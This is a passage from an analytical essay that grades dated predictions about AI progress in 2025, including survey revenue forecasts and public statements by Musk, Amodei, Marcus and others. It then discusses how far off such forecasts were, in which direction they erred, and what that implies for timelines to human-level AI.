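The revenue forecast was the biggest surprise. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

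These forecasters leaned towards early arrival dates, as many public speakers do, but they underestimated more measures than they overestimated. Their overestimates show that answering a survey doesn't always make people too cautious.

### Public statements that have come due

Public statements are harder to score fairly because it is easy to remember only the embarrassing ones. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects dated predictions every year and judges the ones that have come due. The table lists every prediction about 2025 in her latest review, regardless of her verdict, including one of her own.

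| Speaker | Original wording | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | "something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved" (about a word puzzle) | 2025 | False, too pessimistic |
| teortaxesTex | "effectively o3 level models fitting into 256 Gb VRAM by Q3 2025" | September 2025 | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher | "next year we mostly don't use Adam anymore" (a standard training algorithm) | October 2025 | Partially correct |
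| Elon Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false; disputable |
| Aidan McLau | "an o-series model solves a millennium prize math problem in 2025" (60% likely) | End of 2025 | False |
| Victor Taelin | "HOC will have AGI by end of 2025" (HOC is his company) | End of 2025 | False |
| Gary Marcus | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of difficult tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
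| Dario Amodei | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False; disputed |
| @kimmonismus | "it will replace 50% of all white collar jobs" (about the AI agent Manus) | Within six months | False |
| Miles Brundage | "the answer seems to be this year" (for AI that could cause a very serious incident) | End of 2025 | Likely false; disputable |
| @chatgpt21 | "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year" | End of 2025 | False; the best score was 37.2% |

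Eight of the nine false predictions expected too much of AI. Taylor warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the next year or two tend to expect something impressive.

Whether Amodei's prediction was right depends on what "the code" means. Taylor rejects counting all lines written anywhere, since a trivial script can produce millions. She thinks a better measure is AI's share of the code that big technology companies put into use, and that this share was below 90%. One reader argued that counting all lines was a natural reading, but still thought Amodei was probably wrong.

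The case against Brundage is weaker. He predicted that AI would have dangerous capabilities in 2025, and the absence of a disaster doesn't disprove that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" that year. OpenAI's definition of "high" includes models that can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat.

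The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the "loudest" predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The four wrong ones were the predictions by Musk and Amodei in the table, Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Together, the two lists contain 14 different settled statements, of which two were right, one was partly right and 11 were wrong.

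Taylor had not yet judged the predictions for 2026, and Musk's shows how hard that will be. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". He has since declared that it has arrived, without naming the system.

### How wrong, and in which direction

Marking a prediction true or false doesn't show how far off it was or how confident the forecaster was. Taylor marked teortaxesTex's prediction false because a suitable model came out one quarter late. McLau gave his prediction a 40% chance of failing. A company leader whose forecasts all came true a few months late would score zero on either list, although the forecasts would still be useful.

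Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most in forecasts for the last 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In his judgement, readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

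Todd's ranking is the opposite of what AI Impacts' advice would suggest, but it is one person's assessment. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some stake in early forecasts looking good, though he also counts his own as too slow. Some public forecasters known for early dates also say their forecasts were too slow. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that agentic coding, in which AI systems do programming work themselves, had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

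Public statements and survey answers can have errors of similar size, as two benchmark forecasts show. The X user who predicted 75% on Humanity's Last Exam named about twice the actual score, while LEAP's median expert named less than half the score that GPT-5.2 soon achieved on LiveCodeBench Pro. These were different tests, and another pair of forecasts could give a different impression. Neither Todd nor Taylor had public statements paired with survey answers about the same milestone.

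### From next year's milestones to human-level AI

Few public statements are precise enough to score. Altman did not define "AGI", so people may still be arguing about whether his prediction came true after its deadline of January 2029. The record also depends on which statements people saved, and they are more likely to save a famous person's wrong prediction than an obscure one that came true.

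Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores may also be of little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree by decades about arrival if one thinks the benchmarks measure most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hardest parts of ordinary work.

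The 2016 ESPAI respondents' dates for narrow tasks were roughly right on average as of 2023, but their dates for HLMI and FAOL were 77 years apart. At least one of those two dates must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which from their success in predicting when AI would write school essays.
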